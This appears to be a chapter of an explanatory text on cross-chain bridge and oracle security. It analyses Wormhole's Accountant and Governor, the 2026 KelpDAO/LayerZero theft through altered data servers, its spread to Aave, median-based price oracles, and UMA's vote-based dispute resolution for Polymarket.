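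Wormhole's 19 guardians are separate companies with their own security staff, so an attack through one employee, like the one on Ronin, would be much harder there. But the guardians share software that Wormhole releases, and a serious flaw in it could affect them all at once.

### Wormhole's second line of defence

Wormhole has two further checks on token transfers, the Global Accountant and the Governor. They are designed for cases where a connected blockchain or one of its contracts goes wrong.

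#### The Global Accountant

The Global Accountant is a contract on Wormchain that records how many tokens should be on each blockchain. It allows no more wrapped tokens to leave a blockchain than users have sent there.

Suppose users have moved 1,000 ETH from Ethereum to a small blockchain, and an attacker takes over that blockchain and creates 50,000 fake wrapped ETH. The attacker can exchange at most 1,000 of them for real ETH. After that, the recorded balance is zero, and the Accountant rejects any further transfer because it would make the balance negative. The small blockchain's legitimate users may lose everything, but wrapped ETH on other blockchains remains backed.

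Wormhole's *Integrity Checkers* describes how the guardians apply this rule. Before signing a transfer, each guardian reports it to the Accountant. When 13 reports agree, the Accountant tries to update the balances, and the guardians sign only if the update succeeds. Each guardian also checks that the transfer matches its own observation before signing, so the Accountant can block messages but cannot create or alter them. The same limit made bus guardians safer in cars and aircraft.

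Like a fail-closed guardian, the Accountant can halt the bridge, because all token transfers stop if Wormchain stops. The guardians can also deadlock if between 7 and 12 of them switch the Accountant off. If seven do, the 12 still using it never sign, because the Accountant needs 13 reports. The other seven can't approve transfers alone, because that takes 13 guardians. Once 13 have switched it off, they can approve transfers without the rest.

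The rule has gaps even when everyone follows it. It covers only transfers between blockchains, so it doesn't stop a thief from creating fake tokens and selling them on the same blockchain. A compromised blockchain can also report a false deposit of its own currency. The Accountant would not reject this, because a deposit raises the recorded balances and so can never make one negative.

A supply limit also gives little protection to a blockchain that holds a lot of money. In September 2026, someone used tokens that should never have existed to withdraw about 4,000 bitcoin, then worth $320 million, from Liquid, a network for moving bitcoin. Protos' *How 4,000 BTC walked out of Blockstream's Liquid Network* reports that the withdrawal had the required 11 valid signatures out of 15. Afterwards, 197 bitcoin remained to back 4,205 tokens. The withdrawal was therefore smaller than the amount users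 had legitimately deposited, so a limit like the Accountant's would have allowed it.

#### The Governor

A delay on large withdrawals would have given Liquid's operators time to investigate. Wormhole's Governor imposes such a delay. For each blockchain, it limits the dollar value that can leave in any 24 hours and sets a lower threshold above which a single transfer counts as large. Every large transfer waits 24 hours before the guardians sign it. Smaller transfers go through immediately until they reach the daily limit, and the rest wait until there is room under the limit.

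The waiting time does not stop a theft by itself. Suppose the daily limit is $10 million, transfers of $1 million or more count as large, and a thief tries to remove $50 million. A single transfer would wait a day. If the thief split it into 100 transfers of $500,000, 20 would go through at once and 80 would wait. The Governor releases small transfers after 24 hours, even if that exceeds the limit, so the thief would have the whole $50 million after a day unless someone intervened.

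Each guardian keeps its own queue and can delete a suspicious transfer from it. Wormhole's *Modify Governor whitepaper to include information about Flow Cancelling* notes that seven deletions are enough to stop a transfer, because that leaves only 12 guardians to sign. Here it is useful that seven guardians can block a transfer, though the same power is dangerous when they are corrupt.

The Governor therefore depends on fast detection. At Ronin, a 24-hour delay would have run out five days before anyone noticed the theft. In its post-mortem, Sky Mavis promised a stronger safeguard for its new bridge, requiring a person's involvement in any withdrawal of that size.

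The Governor also depends on an oracle for the prices it uses to convert tokens into dollars. It uses the higher of a live market price and a minimum built into its code, so a falsely low live price cannot make a large transfer look smaller than it would at the minimum price. If the live price is falsely high, the only effect is unnecessary delays.

Legitimate traffic can also cause delays. By June 2024, several blockchains were often close to their limits, and customers had to wait. Wormhole (2024) responded by subtracting incoming transfers of certain dollar tokens from the outgoing total. Moving $1 million of these tokens in and out of a blockchain no longer uses up its limit, but a theft that drains the blockchain still does.

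#### What they contain

| What has gone wrong | Global Accountant | Governor |
|---|---|---|
| One connected blockchain is compromised | Limits withdrawals of other blockchains' tokens to the amount sent there | Delays large transfers so that guardians can stop them |
| A contract creates tokens without checking signatures | Applies the same limit, but only when the tokens leave that blockchain | Applies the same delay, but only when the tokens leave that blockchain |
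| 7 to 12 guardians are corrupt | Cannot stop them from halting the bridge | Cannot stop them from halting the bridge |
| 13 guardians are corrupt | No protection | No protection |

The February 2022 contract flaw belongs in the second row. The Accountant could not have stopped the attacker from creating 120,000 fake tokens on Solana, but it could have limited how many the attacker exchanged for real ETH on Ethereum.

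Neither check protects against a Ronin-style theft of 13 keys. Both run before the guardians sign, and the contract that pays out the money verifies only the signatures, so an attacker with 13 keys can skip both checks and sign a withdrawal. The attacker can also replace the Accountant or edit its balances, a power Wormhole gave the guardians so they could correct mistakes.

### Fewer guardians on some blockchains

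A guardian observes a blockchain directly by running a full copy of it, which becomes expensive with dozens of blockchains. In 2026, Wormhole's guardians began to share this work. In July, Wormhole's *Delegated Guardian Set* (2026) listed 29 blockchains that only seven guardians had to observe, including large ones such as Arbitrum and Polygon. All 19 guardians still observed Ethereum and Solana.

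When at least five of the seven report the same event, the remaining guardians accept the report and sign. The finished message still carries 13 signatures, so existing contracts accept it without change.

On these blockchains, however, at most seven of the 13 signatures can come from guardians that observed the event, so at least six come from guardians that relied on the others. If five of the seven observers are corrupt, they can report a deposit that never happened, and the honest guardians will sign it. The number of corrupt guardians needed for a false approval falls from 13 to five, although 13 signatures are still required. The number needed to block messages from one of these blockchains falls from seven to three.

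Wormhole acknowledges that observation now depends on fewer nodes, but two things limit the danger. Five corrupt observers control only the reports from blockchains assigned to them, and the Accountant and Governor still apply because the other guardians are honest. If the small blockchain in the earlier example had seven observers and five were corrupt, those five could take the 1,000 ETH that users had sent there, but no other ETH.

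The risk grows as the same companies are assigned to more blockchains. If the same seven companies observe all 29, an attacker who breaks into five of them compromises the reports from every blockchain. If each blockchain has a different group, the attacker has to break into more companies each time. The guardians vote on the groups and thresholds, so 13 corrupt guardians could also lower the threshold for any blockchain.

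A delegated message relies on honest guardians believing a report, so the design also makes bridges more prone to a failure in which an uncorrupted guardian approves false data.

### Limits that survive a corrupt quorum

A limit must be enforced where the money leaves, either in the contract itself or in a node with a separate key, if it is to hold after an attacker steals a full quorum of keys. Liu and colleagues propose that before a contract pays, a separate reporter must confirm that somebody made a matching deposit on the other blockchain. The Ronin attacker had five valid signatures but had made no matching deposit, so an honest reporter would have refused to confirm one.

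They tested the bookkeeping rule on more than 10 million past transfers across 11 bridges. It flagged all 2,305 transfers known to belong to the 12 attacks, along with 568 others, or about one extra alert for every 18,000 transfers. Of those extra alerts, 24 appeared to belong to attacks nobody had reported. Gosmar and Dahl's sentinel raised false alarms far more often, but judging whether a message is malicious is a harder task.

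Liu and colleagues also monitored part of Wormhole's live traffic from October 2024 to June 2025. They got 103 alerts from more than 202,000 transfers, all of them false alarms caused by their own code or the data services it used. They saw no real attacks, so the trial provides evidence about false alarms but little evidence about how well their system detects attacks.

To test prevention, the researchers added the reporter to a copy of Wormhole's contract and switched off its signature checks, as if an attacker already had the keys. The contract processed 97 legitimate transfers and rejected all three fraudulent ones. The change took fewer than 40 lines of code and added about $1 to the cost of a transfer on Ethereum. Three frauds are a small sample, but the rule is simple enough that the case for it rests more on its logic than on the number of trials.

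The reporter can only withhold a payment. If an attacker steals only the reporter's key, the contract still requires the guardians' signatures. Stealing both sets of keys would defeat the design, so different people should hold the two sets on different systems.

This protection works only if a smart contract holds the money. Bitcoin has no smart contracts of this kind, so whoever held Chainflip's signing key could move its bitcoin directly. Liu and colleagues excluded such thefts from their study.

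A spending cap in the contract is cruder but does not depend on another node. If C is the most that can leave in a day and T the number of days before someone stops the withdrawals, the loss is at most

C × T.

With a withdrawal cap of $20 million a day, Ronin would have lost at most $120 million in the six days before anyone noticed the theft, instead of $624 million. If someone had noticed within a day, it would have lost at most $20 million. A cap also delays honest customers who want to withdraw more, which is most likely during a panic.

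#### Who can change the limits

A cap or a reporter gives little protection if the guardians can remove it. At Wormhole, 13 votes can upgrade the contracts, so an attacker with 13 keys could approve an upgrade that removes the cap and then take the money. A bridge could delay upgrades by a week, longer than Ronin took to discover its theft, and let an independent group cancel them. But that group could also block urgent repairs, including a fix for a flaw like Wormhole's in 2022.

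The signing key needs the same protection. On November 18, 2026, an attacker replaced the key used to verify withdrawals on the Ethereum bridge of Gonka, a computing network for AI. The bridge's contract then accepted the attacker's transactions as genuine. Coin Insider's *Gonka AI Bridge Exploit Drains Estimated $1.05 Million* reports that the attacker took the remaining dollar tokens and created unbacked tokens.

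At the time of the report, nobody had explained how the attacker changed the key. There was no evidence that the attacker had stolen an existing key or corrupted Gonka's validators, and Gonka's AI services continued to run normally. Honest validators cannot protect a contract once a different key controls it. In April, an attacker had forged a message to another bridge, Hyperbridge, and changed who controlled a token contract, according to Protos' *Hyperbridge exploited less than two weeks after April Fools' day hack prank*.

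A week's delay would be hard to apply to keys that change routinely, as Gonka's and Chainflip's do. A contract can instead require the outgoing signers to approve the incoming key. This keeps outsiders from installing their own key but lets a corrupt quorum choose its successors.

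## The KelpDAO theft: a working guardian fed false data

On April 18, 2026, an attacker took 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, from a bridge. The bridge's only guardian approved a transfer that had never happened, because the servers it used to read the blockchain gave it false data. The attacker did not steal a guardian's key or exploit a flaw in a contract.

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ETH its holders have deposited to earn rewards. Holders can move rsETH between blockchains over a bridge that KelpDAO built on LayerZero, a system for sending messages from one blockchain to another. As with Wormhole, a contract on Ethereum locks the original tokens and releases them once a guardian confirms that somebody has destroyed the same number of copies on another blockchain.

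LayerZero calls a guardian a "decentralized verifier network", though a single company may run the entire network. Each application chooses which verifiers must approve its messages. KelpDAO required only one verifier for messages from the Unichain blockchain to Ethereum. LayerZero Labs, the company that developed LayerZero, ran that verifier.

### Six weeks from break-in to theft

The incident report that LayerZero (2026) published on May 18 gives this timeline, with times in UTC:

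| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 6 | The attacker deceives a LayerZero developer and gains access to the developer's computer |
| March 30 to April 16 | The attacker uses the developer's access to explore LayerZero's cloud systems |
| April 16 to 18 | The attacker alters two servers that the verifier uses to read blockchains |
| April 18, 16:30 | The attacker starts flooding outside servers with traffic to make them unavailable |
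| April 18, 17:35 | The contract on Ethereum accepts a false message and releases 116,500 rsETH |

The security firms CrowdStrike and Mandiant, which LayerZero hired to investigate, attributed the attack to North Korea.

KelpDAO noticed the theft and paused its contracts within 46 minutes, according to BlockSec's *The Decentralization Dilemma* (2026). This saved about $95 million. The verifier had also approved a second false message, for 40,000 rsETH, but the transfer failed because KelpDAO had already frozen the receiving address.

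### What the verifier could see

The verifier learned about Unichain by querying servers that each held a copy of that blockchain. LayerZero ran some of these servers and used outside providers for others. The attacker altered two of the servers that LayerZero ran.

The altered servers gave false answers only to the verifier. They gave correct answers to LayerZero's monitoring tools, so the monitoring showed nothing wrong.

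Several safeguards worked as designed but did not prevent the theft. The signing keys stayed secret, and the contract on Ethereum correctly checked the signatures. The verifier also had a rule to wait until a transaction was unlikely to be reversed, but the false data showed an invented transaction as already meeting this condition.

LayerZero's verifier itself consisted of several signing servers, and the contract required signatures from a quorum of them. But they all depended on the same data servers, so they produced a full set of valid signatures for a false message.

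Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) notes that Unichain had sent only 307 messages on this route when Ethereum accepted message number 308. Anyone who compared the two blockchains using servers that returned accurate data could easily have seen that message 308 did not exist. The verifier's job was to compare them, but it could not do so correctly because it received false data about one of them.

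### A Byzantine fault in the data

The altered servers gave different answers to different nodes, which is called a Byzantine fault. In the battery network, a compromised price oracle could do the same by reporting $40 to the guardian and $12 to the company's monitoring dashboard. The dashboard would look normal while the guardian approved overpriced orders.

To detect such a fault, a monitor has to compare its own data with the data the guardian received. Querying the same server again is not enough. LayerZero has said it is developing a tool that compares the verifier's view of a blockchain with those of independent observers.

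#### The fallback

LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, explains that the outage triggered a switch to the altered servers. The outside servers were uncompromised, so the attacker succeeded without needing to corrupt them.

A fallback like this works well when servers fail by crashing, because any server that still answers is probably correct. It is dangerous when some servers may be compromised, because an attacker can stop the others from answering and leave only the false answers.

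The effect depends on how the verifier counts its data servers' answers. With five servers, it could accept whatever most of the responding servers report, or it could require matching answers from at least three of the five, however many respond.

| State of the five servers | Majority of those that respond | At least three of all five |
|---|---|---|
| 2 altered, 3 honest and responding | Rejects the false message | Rejects the false message |
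| 2 altered, 3 honest but silenced | Accepts the false message | Stops signing |
| 2 honest and responding, 3 crashed | Keeps working correctly | Stops signing |

An engineer might prefer the first rule because it keeps the bridge running through an ordinary outage, as the last row shows. The second rule gives up some liveness to protect safety.

LayerZero's actual rule may have been weaker than either. According to COIN360, KelpDAO cited a review by the analysis firm Chainalysis that found the verifier's default settings required an answer from only one data server. If so, a single altered server was enough to make the verifier accept false data once it began relying on that server.

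The bridge failed open at the verifier, which kept signing after it lost its outside sources. It had looked fail-closed because the contract released nothing without the verifier's signature. A company that wants a fail-closed guardian therefore has to check what the guardian does when its own inputs disappear.

The outage could also have served as a warning. According to the May report, it began 65 minutes before the theft. In its first statement, LayerZero said it began at 17:20, only 15 minutes before. Either would have been enough time for an automatic rule to stop the verifier, but 15 minutes might have been too short for a person to investigate and decide.

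### Who chose a single verifier?

The quorum was 1 of 1, so deceiving LayerZero's verifier was enough to get the false message approved. A second required verifier with accurate data would have found no message 308 on Unichain and refused to sign, blocking the message.

In its first statement, LayerZero blamed KelpDAO for this setting. It wrote that it had consistently recommended using several verifiers and had discussed this with KelpDAO, and that its own protocol had worked exactly as intended.

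KelpDAO replied that LayerZero's guides and code examples used a single verifier. Unchained's *Kelp DAO claims LayerZero approved the setup it blamed* reports KelpDAO's account that the two companies reviewed the setting in eight meetings over about two and a half years and that LayerZero never called it a serious risk.

KelpDAO also pointed to an analysis by the data company Dune. In a post quoted by ForkLog, Dune reported that of about 2,665 LayerZero contracts active in the previous 90 days, 47% required only one verifier, 45% required two, and about 5% required three or more. This is good evidence that KelpDAO's choice was common, but it does not show what LayerZero advised or how many of those contracts held much money.

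LayerZero disputed the claim about its defaults. In a statement published by CryptoNewz (2026), it said that almost all of its default settings used several verifiers, and that any lone verifier listed in a template was a placeholder that rejected every message until the developer chose real verifiers.

On May 8, LayerZero (2026) apologised for its communication and wrote that "we made a mistake" in letting its verifier act alone for high-value transactions. It had not monitored what its verifier was protecting. The incident report ten days later held the application responsible for the number of verifiers, and the verifier's operator, LayerZero itself, responsible for the data servers. The report added that KelpDAO had reduced the number of verifiers it required from two to one.

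In September, Evercrest Technologies, the company behind KelpDAO, sued LayerZero and its co-founder Bryan Pellegrino in British Columbia for negligence, negligent misrepresentation and defamation. According to The Block's *KelpDAO sues LayerZero* (2026), Evercrest alleges that LayerZero wrote in February 2024 that there was "no problem" with using its default setting, and in March directed Evercrest to use a single verifier. Evercrest also alleges that LayerZero had warned another developer about the risks of the defaults. Pellegrino called the claim meritless.

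The blockchain can show when KelpDAO changed the setting but not what advice it had received. The theft needed both weaknesses, but KelpDAO could inspect only one of them without LayerZero's help. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) points out that anyone could read the number of verifiers on the blockchain. The verifier's fallback, however, was part of LayerZero's internal systems.

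### How the loss reached Aave

The attacker could borrow against the stolen rsETH instead of selling all of it, because Aave, a service that lends cryptocurrency to anyone who deposits enough collateral, accepted rsETH. The attacker deposited 89,567 of the stolen tokens there, worth about $221 million, and borrowed about $193 million, almost all of it in WETH, a token version of ETH.

Aave's contracts worked correctly, and so did its price oracle, which reported the market price of rsETH. But that price did not reflect the bridge's sudden loss of most of the tokens backing the copies of rsETH on other blockchains. The stolen tokens were genuine, so Aave's contracts could not distinguish them from other rsETH.

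A lender has bad debt when a borrower does not repay and the collateral has become worth less than the loan. Aave's estimate of its bad debt depended on how KelpDAO would divide the loss. On April 20, there were 152,577 rsETH on other blockchains, but the bridge held 40,373 to back them, a shortage of 112,204.

Aave estimated its bad debt at $123.7 million if every holder shared the loss equally, which would cut the value of each rsETH by 15.12%. It estimated $230.1 million if only holders on other blockchains bore the loss, which would cut the value of their tokens by 73.54%.

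Aave's high lending limit made the damage worse by letting some users borrow $93 against every $100 of rsETH. After a 15.12% fall, that collateral would be worth $84.88, leaving $8.12 of the loan uncovered. BlockSec notes that Spark, a competing lender, allowed only $72. A loan at that limit would have been fully covered after the same fall, although a 73.54% fall would have left $45.54 uncovered.

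The theft also affected people who had never owned rsETH. Borrowers had taken nearly all the WETH in several of Aave's lending pools, so depositors could not withdraw theirs. Aave began freezing rsETH about 85 minutes after the theft. On April 20 it stopped new WETH loans on Ethereum and four other blockchains, although the attacker had used Aave on only two of the five.

Investors withdrew more than $15 billion from blockchain-based financial services within 48 hours, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *KelpDAO chain reaction*. The withdrawals were about 50 times the value of the stolen tokens, though most were people moving their own money to safety. At least nine services took emergency measures.

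LayerZero had said there was "zero contagion" because no other application on its system lost money. This was true of those applications but left out Aave and its depositors. The other applications may also have escaped losses partly because the attacker didn't target them. Any that relied on LayerZero's verifier alone for messages from Unichain would presumably have accepted false ones too.

#### Emergency powers

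On April 21, a council with emergency powers over the Arbitrum blockchain moved 30,766 of the attacker's ETH, worth about $71 million, to a frozen account. Aave then lowered its bad-debt estimates to $62.4 million and $162.5 million, assuming the money would go towards backing rsETH.

The council did this without the attacker's key, by temporarily changing a contract that controls messages to Arbitrum. BlockSec considered the action justified but noted that the council could use the same power to move anyone's assets on Arbitrum. An attacker who took over the council could therefore do far more damage than one who took over KelpDAO's verifier.

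As with Wormhole in 2022, others paid to replace the stolen funds. A recovery fund raised more than $300 million, including 10,000 ETH from LayerZero, half of it as a loan to Aave, according to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026). CryptoNinjas' *Kelp DAO Restores 116K rsETH as Aave Confirms Full Recovery* reports that KelpDAO returned the last of the missing tokens to the bridge on May 25 and that Aave's markets were operating normally.

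### Would the remedies have worked?

#### More verifiers

LayerZero's verifier no longer signs for applications that rely on it alone. The company is also changing its defaults to require five verifiers where possible and at least three elsewhere. An application can still rely on a single verifier run by another company.

More verifiers would have stopped the April attack if at least one of them had read Unichain through uncompromised servers. But requiring all five to sign weakens liveness, because any one of them can block a message by going offline.

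The protection disappears if all the verifiers read from the same provider. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting any given provider. If three verifiers use separate providers and the attempts are independent, the chance of deceiving all three is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. If they share a provider, the chance is one in ten, the same as for a single verifier, because corrupting that provider would be enough to get valid signatures from all three honest companies.

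A shared fallback can have the same effect. Three verifiers might normally use different providers but all switch to the same one in an outage. An attacker who controlled that provider could take the others offline and feed false data to all three verifiers, much as happened in April.

Ahmadvand and colleagues therefore judge verifiers' independence by whether they share an operating organisation, a hosting account, a data provider, or the software that reads the blockchain. They score a bridge on whichever of these its verifiers share most widely. Separate blockchain addresses do not prove independence, so an assessor may need evidence from the operators.

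After the theft, KelpDAO moved its bridge to Chainlink, whose networks require at least 16 independent operators, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO ditches LayerZero for Chainlink's cross-chain infrastructure following $292 million exploit*. Sixteen operators should be much harder to deceive than one, provided they don't all get their data from the same place.

#### A second software client

LayerZero is writing a second version of its verifier software in a different programming language and plans to require both versions to approve each message. This protects against a programming mistake in one of them. It would not have stopped the April attack by itself, because the verifier's software had no known flaw, and a second correct program reading the same false data would have approved the same false message.

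Using different software on the data servers would have helped more, because the attacker altered one particular program on two servers and would have needed a different alteration for a server running another program. But the attacker already had access to LayerZero's cloud systems, so different software might only have slowed the attack. A server outside those systems would have been a stronger safeguard.

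#### Quorums over data sources

LayerZero's verifier now requires agreement among several data sources that span different providers, hosting environments and locations, which is the most direct remedy for the April attack. If the quorum had included at least one outside source and stayed fixed during the outage, the two altered servers could not have met it alone. The verifier would have stopped signing, so the attacker would have caused a delay instead of a theft.

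Requiring matching answers from several servers is also the best remedy for verifiers that share sources, although it does not make them independent. Suppose three verifiers all use the same five data servers, and each requires three matching answers. An attacker has to corrupt three servers instead of one, but corrupting those three is enough to deceive every verifier. If the same company runs all five servers, one break-in may still be enough.

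Checking for disagreement between sources would not have worked in April, because once the honest servers were unavailable, only the altered ones were answering, and those could agree with each other. OpenZeppelin passes on advice from the security group SEAL 911 to treat any mismatch as a possible attack. Certora's *What a $290M Bridge Exploit Proves About Single Points of Failure* (2026) adds the missing rule that a bridge should act immediately when several data servers are down or under attack.

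Liu and colleagues proposed an extra reporter for Wormhole that confirms each deposit before a contract pays. This reporter needs its own data sources for the same reason. A reporter that read Unichain through the altered servers would have confirmed message 308.

#### Limits on withdrawals

A withdrawal cap in the contract on Ethereum, like the one suggested for Ronin, would have reduced the loss even if every verifier had received false data. Ahmadvand and colleagues model a limit that starts with an allowance of $1 million and refills at $1 million a day. If defenders stop the attack after one hour, the loss is at most about $1.04 million. KelpDAO took 46 minutes to pause, so this limit would have kept its loss to at most about $1.03 million. Without a limit, the first 116,500 rsETH left in a single transaction before the pause.

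Ahmadvand and colleagues applied the same limit and stop to 72 past bridge attacks and estimated that total losses would have fallen from $3.52 billion to $123 million. This is a best case because it assumes that defenders react much faster than some did. Ronin took six days to discover its theft, so the limit would have allowed a loss of about $7 million there, rather than the modeled $1.04 million.

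A limit of $1 million a day would also be very strict for a bridge of KelpDAO's size. If everyone left, honest users would need more than nine months to withdraw $292 million. A limit of 5% a day, which earns the top score in Ahmadvand and colleagues' assessment, would let them withdraw it in about 20 days. Under that limit, the attacker could have taken at most about $14.6 million on the first day, and would have had far less rsETH to deposit at Aave.

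## Oracles that settle facts by median or by vote

The attackers in the KelpDAO theft could mislead the guardian with altered data servers because it could no longer reach any others. An oracle can reduce this danger by combining reports from many parties. It can settle a price by taking the median of the reports, which is the middle value when they are sorted. It can hold a vote on an event that people may interpret differently, such as whether two governments have reached an agreement.

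### Taking the median

Suppose the battery network replaces its price oracle with seven reporters. Four are honest. They check different sellers and report $11.90, $12.00, $12.10 and $12.30. The other three are corrupt and each report $40. The median is the fourth of the seven values, $12.30. The average would be $24.04, about twice the real price.

If the corrupt reporters all answer $1 instead, the median is $11.90. They can move the result within the range of honest prices but not beyond it. Raising the median above every honest price takes four corrupt reporters, because the median and the three values above it must all be false. If four report $40, the median is $40.

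Chainlink runs the most widely used price oracles on blockchains. Its reporters combine their prices through the Off-Chain Reporting protocol, which Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Is Not Enough*, describe in detail. The number of corrupt reporters that the protocol is designed to tolerate is f, and a round goes as follows:

1. One reporter acts as leader and asks all the others for the current price.
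2. Each reporter gets a price from its own data source, signs it and sends it to the leader.
3. The leader waits for 2f + 1 prices, allows a little extra time for late ones, and sends everyone the full list in order.
4. The reporters check the signatures. They approve the list if enough time has passed since the last update or the price has moved far enough. For the price of ETH in dollars, this normally means an hour or 0.5%.
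5. Once f + 1 reporters have signed the list, they send it to a contract on the blockchain, which gives the median to any other contract that requests it.

If the leader stalls, the other reporters replace it. The ETH price has 31 reporters, so it can tolerate up to 10 faulty ones under the Byzantine generals rule, n = 3f + 1, where n is the number of reporters and f is the number of faulty reporters tolerated.

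That limit is stricter than the "fewer than half" of the battery example because the protocol does not wait for every price. With seven reporters, f is 2 and a list needs only five prices. If three reporters are corrupt and two honest ones are slow, the list could be $12.00, $12.10, $40, $40 and $40, with a median of $40. A corrupt leader could produce the same list by leaving out two honest prices and claiming they never arrived. The three corrupt reporters could also supply all three signatures the list needs. With two corrupt reporters, any list of five has at least three honest prices, so the median stays in the honest range.

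*Chainlink Offchain Reporting Protocol 3.0* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version that can report other kinds of data and keeps the same limit. If crashes bring the total of corrupt and crashed reporters to a third of the network, the protocol may stop, but it should still not accept a false report.

#### How wide the honest range can be

The guarantee weakens as the values from honest reporters move further apart. Zhai and colleagues collected 84,097 lists of ETH prices that Chainlink's reporters had published since 2021, and removed incomplete lists and those with suspicious values. In the remaining 72,711, the gap between the highest and lowest price in a list reached $433.55, or 13.13% of the median. The market was moving fast at the time, and the price on one exchange changed by more than 10% within a few minutes.

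They then simulated what ten colluding reporters could have done with these lists. With an honest leader, false prices moved the median by an average of about seven places in the list of 31. The largest price change in any simulation was 8.47%. One distorted price could shift about $100,000 between users of the services that relied on it, and repeated distortions might add up to millions.

These are estimates of what an attack could achieve. To get the largest effect, an attacker would need to control ten of the 31 reporters in a volatile market. In the battery network, a price 8.47% too high would raise the most a seller could charge from $13.20 to $14.32 a battery. This would add up to $224 to the whole order, much less than the $5,600 overpayment from a false price of $40.

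### When the sources fail together

A median is reliable only when enough of its sources are working, and an oracle can lose sources without anyone noticing. Synthetix, a service for trading tokens that follow the prices of currencies and commodities, discovered this in June 2019. Its single oracle combined prices from several commercial data services and discarded any far from the rest.

One service began to report a Korean won price 1,000 times too high. The oracle should have discarded it, but Synthetix said that an earlier outage had left only two services supplying that price, and that its error reporting had missed this. With only two prices, the oracle had no majority to identify the outlier, so it averaged them and published a price about 500 times too high.

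An automated trading program detected the error and made more than $1 billion in paper profits in under an hour. After users reported the problem, Synthetix's chief technology officer stopped the oracle, which halted all trading. The program's owner agreed to reverse the trades for a reward. Either a third working service or a rule against publishing prices from fewer than three services would probably have prevented the error.

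In February 2020, Synthetix received another wrong price, this time from Chainlink. Nine independent operators were reporting the price of silver, using data from seven providers. During an update, someone entered the wrong settings for the operators' task, so they requested the price of gold instead. Chainlink found that none of the operators or data providers had been compromised. It estimated the effect at less than $40,000 and said it had corrected the price quickly.

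Every reporter honestly and accurately reported the price specified in its settings. The median was within the range of honest reports, but the whole range was wrong. Adding more reporters with the same settings would not have helped. Chainlink called this a human error and "not an oracle issue", which is true of its reporters, but the contract still received the price of gold for silver. The company responded by requiring more people to approve changes to the settings. Breidenbach and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in the protocol's fault model, which does not cover a software error that takes down all the reporters at once.

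#### A circuit breaker

Synthetix's *SIP-65* (2020) cites both incidents as the reason for a circuit breaker, which compares each new price with the price at the last trade. If the two differ by more than a set factor, the contract suspends that token until people have investigated. If the factor is 1.5 and the last price was $200, a new price of $500 triggers a suspension.

A price 500 times too high would trigger the circuit breaker at once, as would the price of gold in place of silver. A false alarm only makes one token unavailable for a while. But an 8.47% distortion would not trigger it, and each price it accepts becomes the reference for the next. An attacker who controlled the oracle could raise the price by 40% three times, with a small trade after each step, and reach 2.7 times the original price without triggering a suspension.

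### Voting on what happened

Some questions don't have numerical answers, so an oracle can't settle them by taking a median. Polymarket is a website where people bet on events by buying tokens that pay $1 if the bet is right and nothing if it is wrong. Someone has to determine the outcome before the tokens can pay, and Polymarket has mostly left this to UMA, an "optimistic" oracle that accepts a proposed answer unless somebody objects.

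At the time of the minerals dispute in March 2025, anyone could propose an outcome by depositing $750. If nobody disputed the proposal within a set period, it became final. If somebody did, the outcome could be decided by a vote of UMA token holders, weighted by how many tokens each held. Most proposals never reach a vote, so the system is cheap to run.

#### The minerals contract

People had bet about $7 million on the disputed contract, which would pay holders of "yes" if Ukraine agreed to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. UMA's voters settled it as "yes". According to Malwa (2025), in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*, the probability implied by the price of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between March 24 and 25, although the two countries had not reached an agreement.

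Many users blamed a single large holder. *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025) identifies an account called BornTooLate.eth, which voted "yes" and held about 1.3 million UMA tokens, making it one of the five largest holders taking part in votes. The holding alone does not show that the account decided the result, because its share of the vote depended on how many tokens others voted with.

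The sums involved are only weak evidence of a deliberate theft. Buying that many tokens would have cost more than $2 million, and the account had been collecting them for over a year. The contract's biggest winner made about $55,000, and its biggest loser lost about $73,000. But a voter can spread bets over several accounts, and can sell the tokens or use them again after the vote. Someone who bought $2 million of tokens and resold them at a 10% loss would have lost only $200,000.

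UMA's supporters denied that this was an attack and said the oracle had worked as intended. Polymarket said the contract had been settled too early and against Polymarket's own clarification of the rules, but it refused refunds because it did not consider the result a "market failure". It promised to work with UMA to prevent a repeat.

Both responses distinguish a correctly conducted vote from a correct answer, and the bettors needed a correct answer. A blockchain contract can check that the votes were counted properly, but not whether Ukraine agreed to a deal.

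#### Why voters might follow the majority

UMA tries to discourage careless or dishonest voting by penalising voters who end up in the minority. This works if most voters expect the others to choose the truth. But suppose a voter believes "no" is correct and thinks "yes" has a 70% chance of winning. Voting "no" carries a 70% risk of a penalty and voting "yes" only 30%, so the voter expects to lose less by backing an answer they believe is false.

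A large holder can therefore influence more votes than it owns if others can guess how it will vote. UMA's voters discuss disputes in public before deciding, and some traders watch UMA.rocks, a group that votes on behalf of many holders, for signs of the result. UMA.rocks cast about 8% of the votes in recent disputes, according to Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026.

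### What changed after the dispute

In May 2025, UMA began showing Polymarket's clarifications in its voting app so that every voter would see them before deciding. This addressed one possible cause of the minerals result, but it did not require voters to follow the clarifications.

In August, UMA's token holders approved a new contract that lets Polymarket restrict who may propose an outcome. Under the proposal for the change, *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025), UMA's voters still settle disputes. Anyone can still dispute an answer (UMA, *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers*, 2025). Risk Labs, the foundation behind UMA, manages the default list of proposers and selects them for their record of accurate proposals.

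The restriction took effect on September 5, and by November there were 177 approved addresses. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month. The declines are promising, but the comparison is UMA's own and covers a short period. The number of disputes later grew with Polymarket's business. Mint reports more than 1,150 disputed bets in the first months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Polymarket said that only 0.2% of its contracts led to a vote.

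A better list of proposers may stop someone from proposing "yes" before a deal exists. It does not limit a large holder's influence once a dispute goes to a vote, and people can dispute correct proposals as well as false ones.

The Journal's analysis suggests that this part of the problem remained. It linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In nearly one in five disputes over the previous year, at least one voter had money on the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest accounts cast more than half the votes, so an attacker might need to corrupt or persuade at most ten holders to get a majority.

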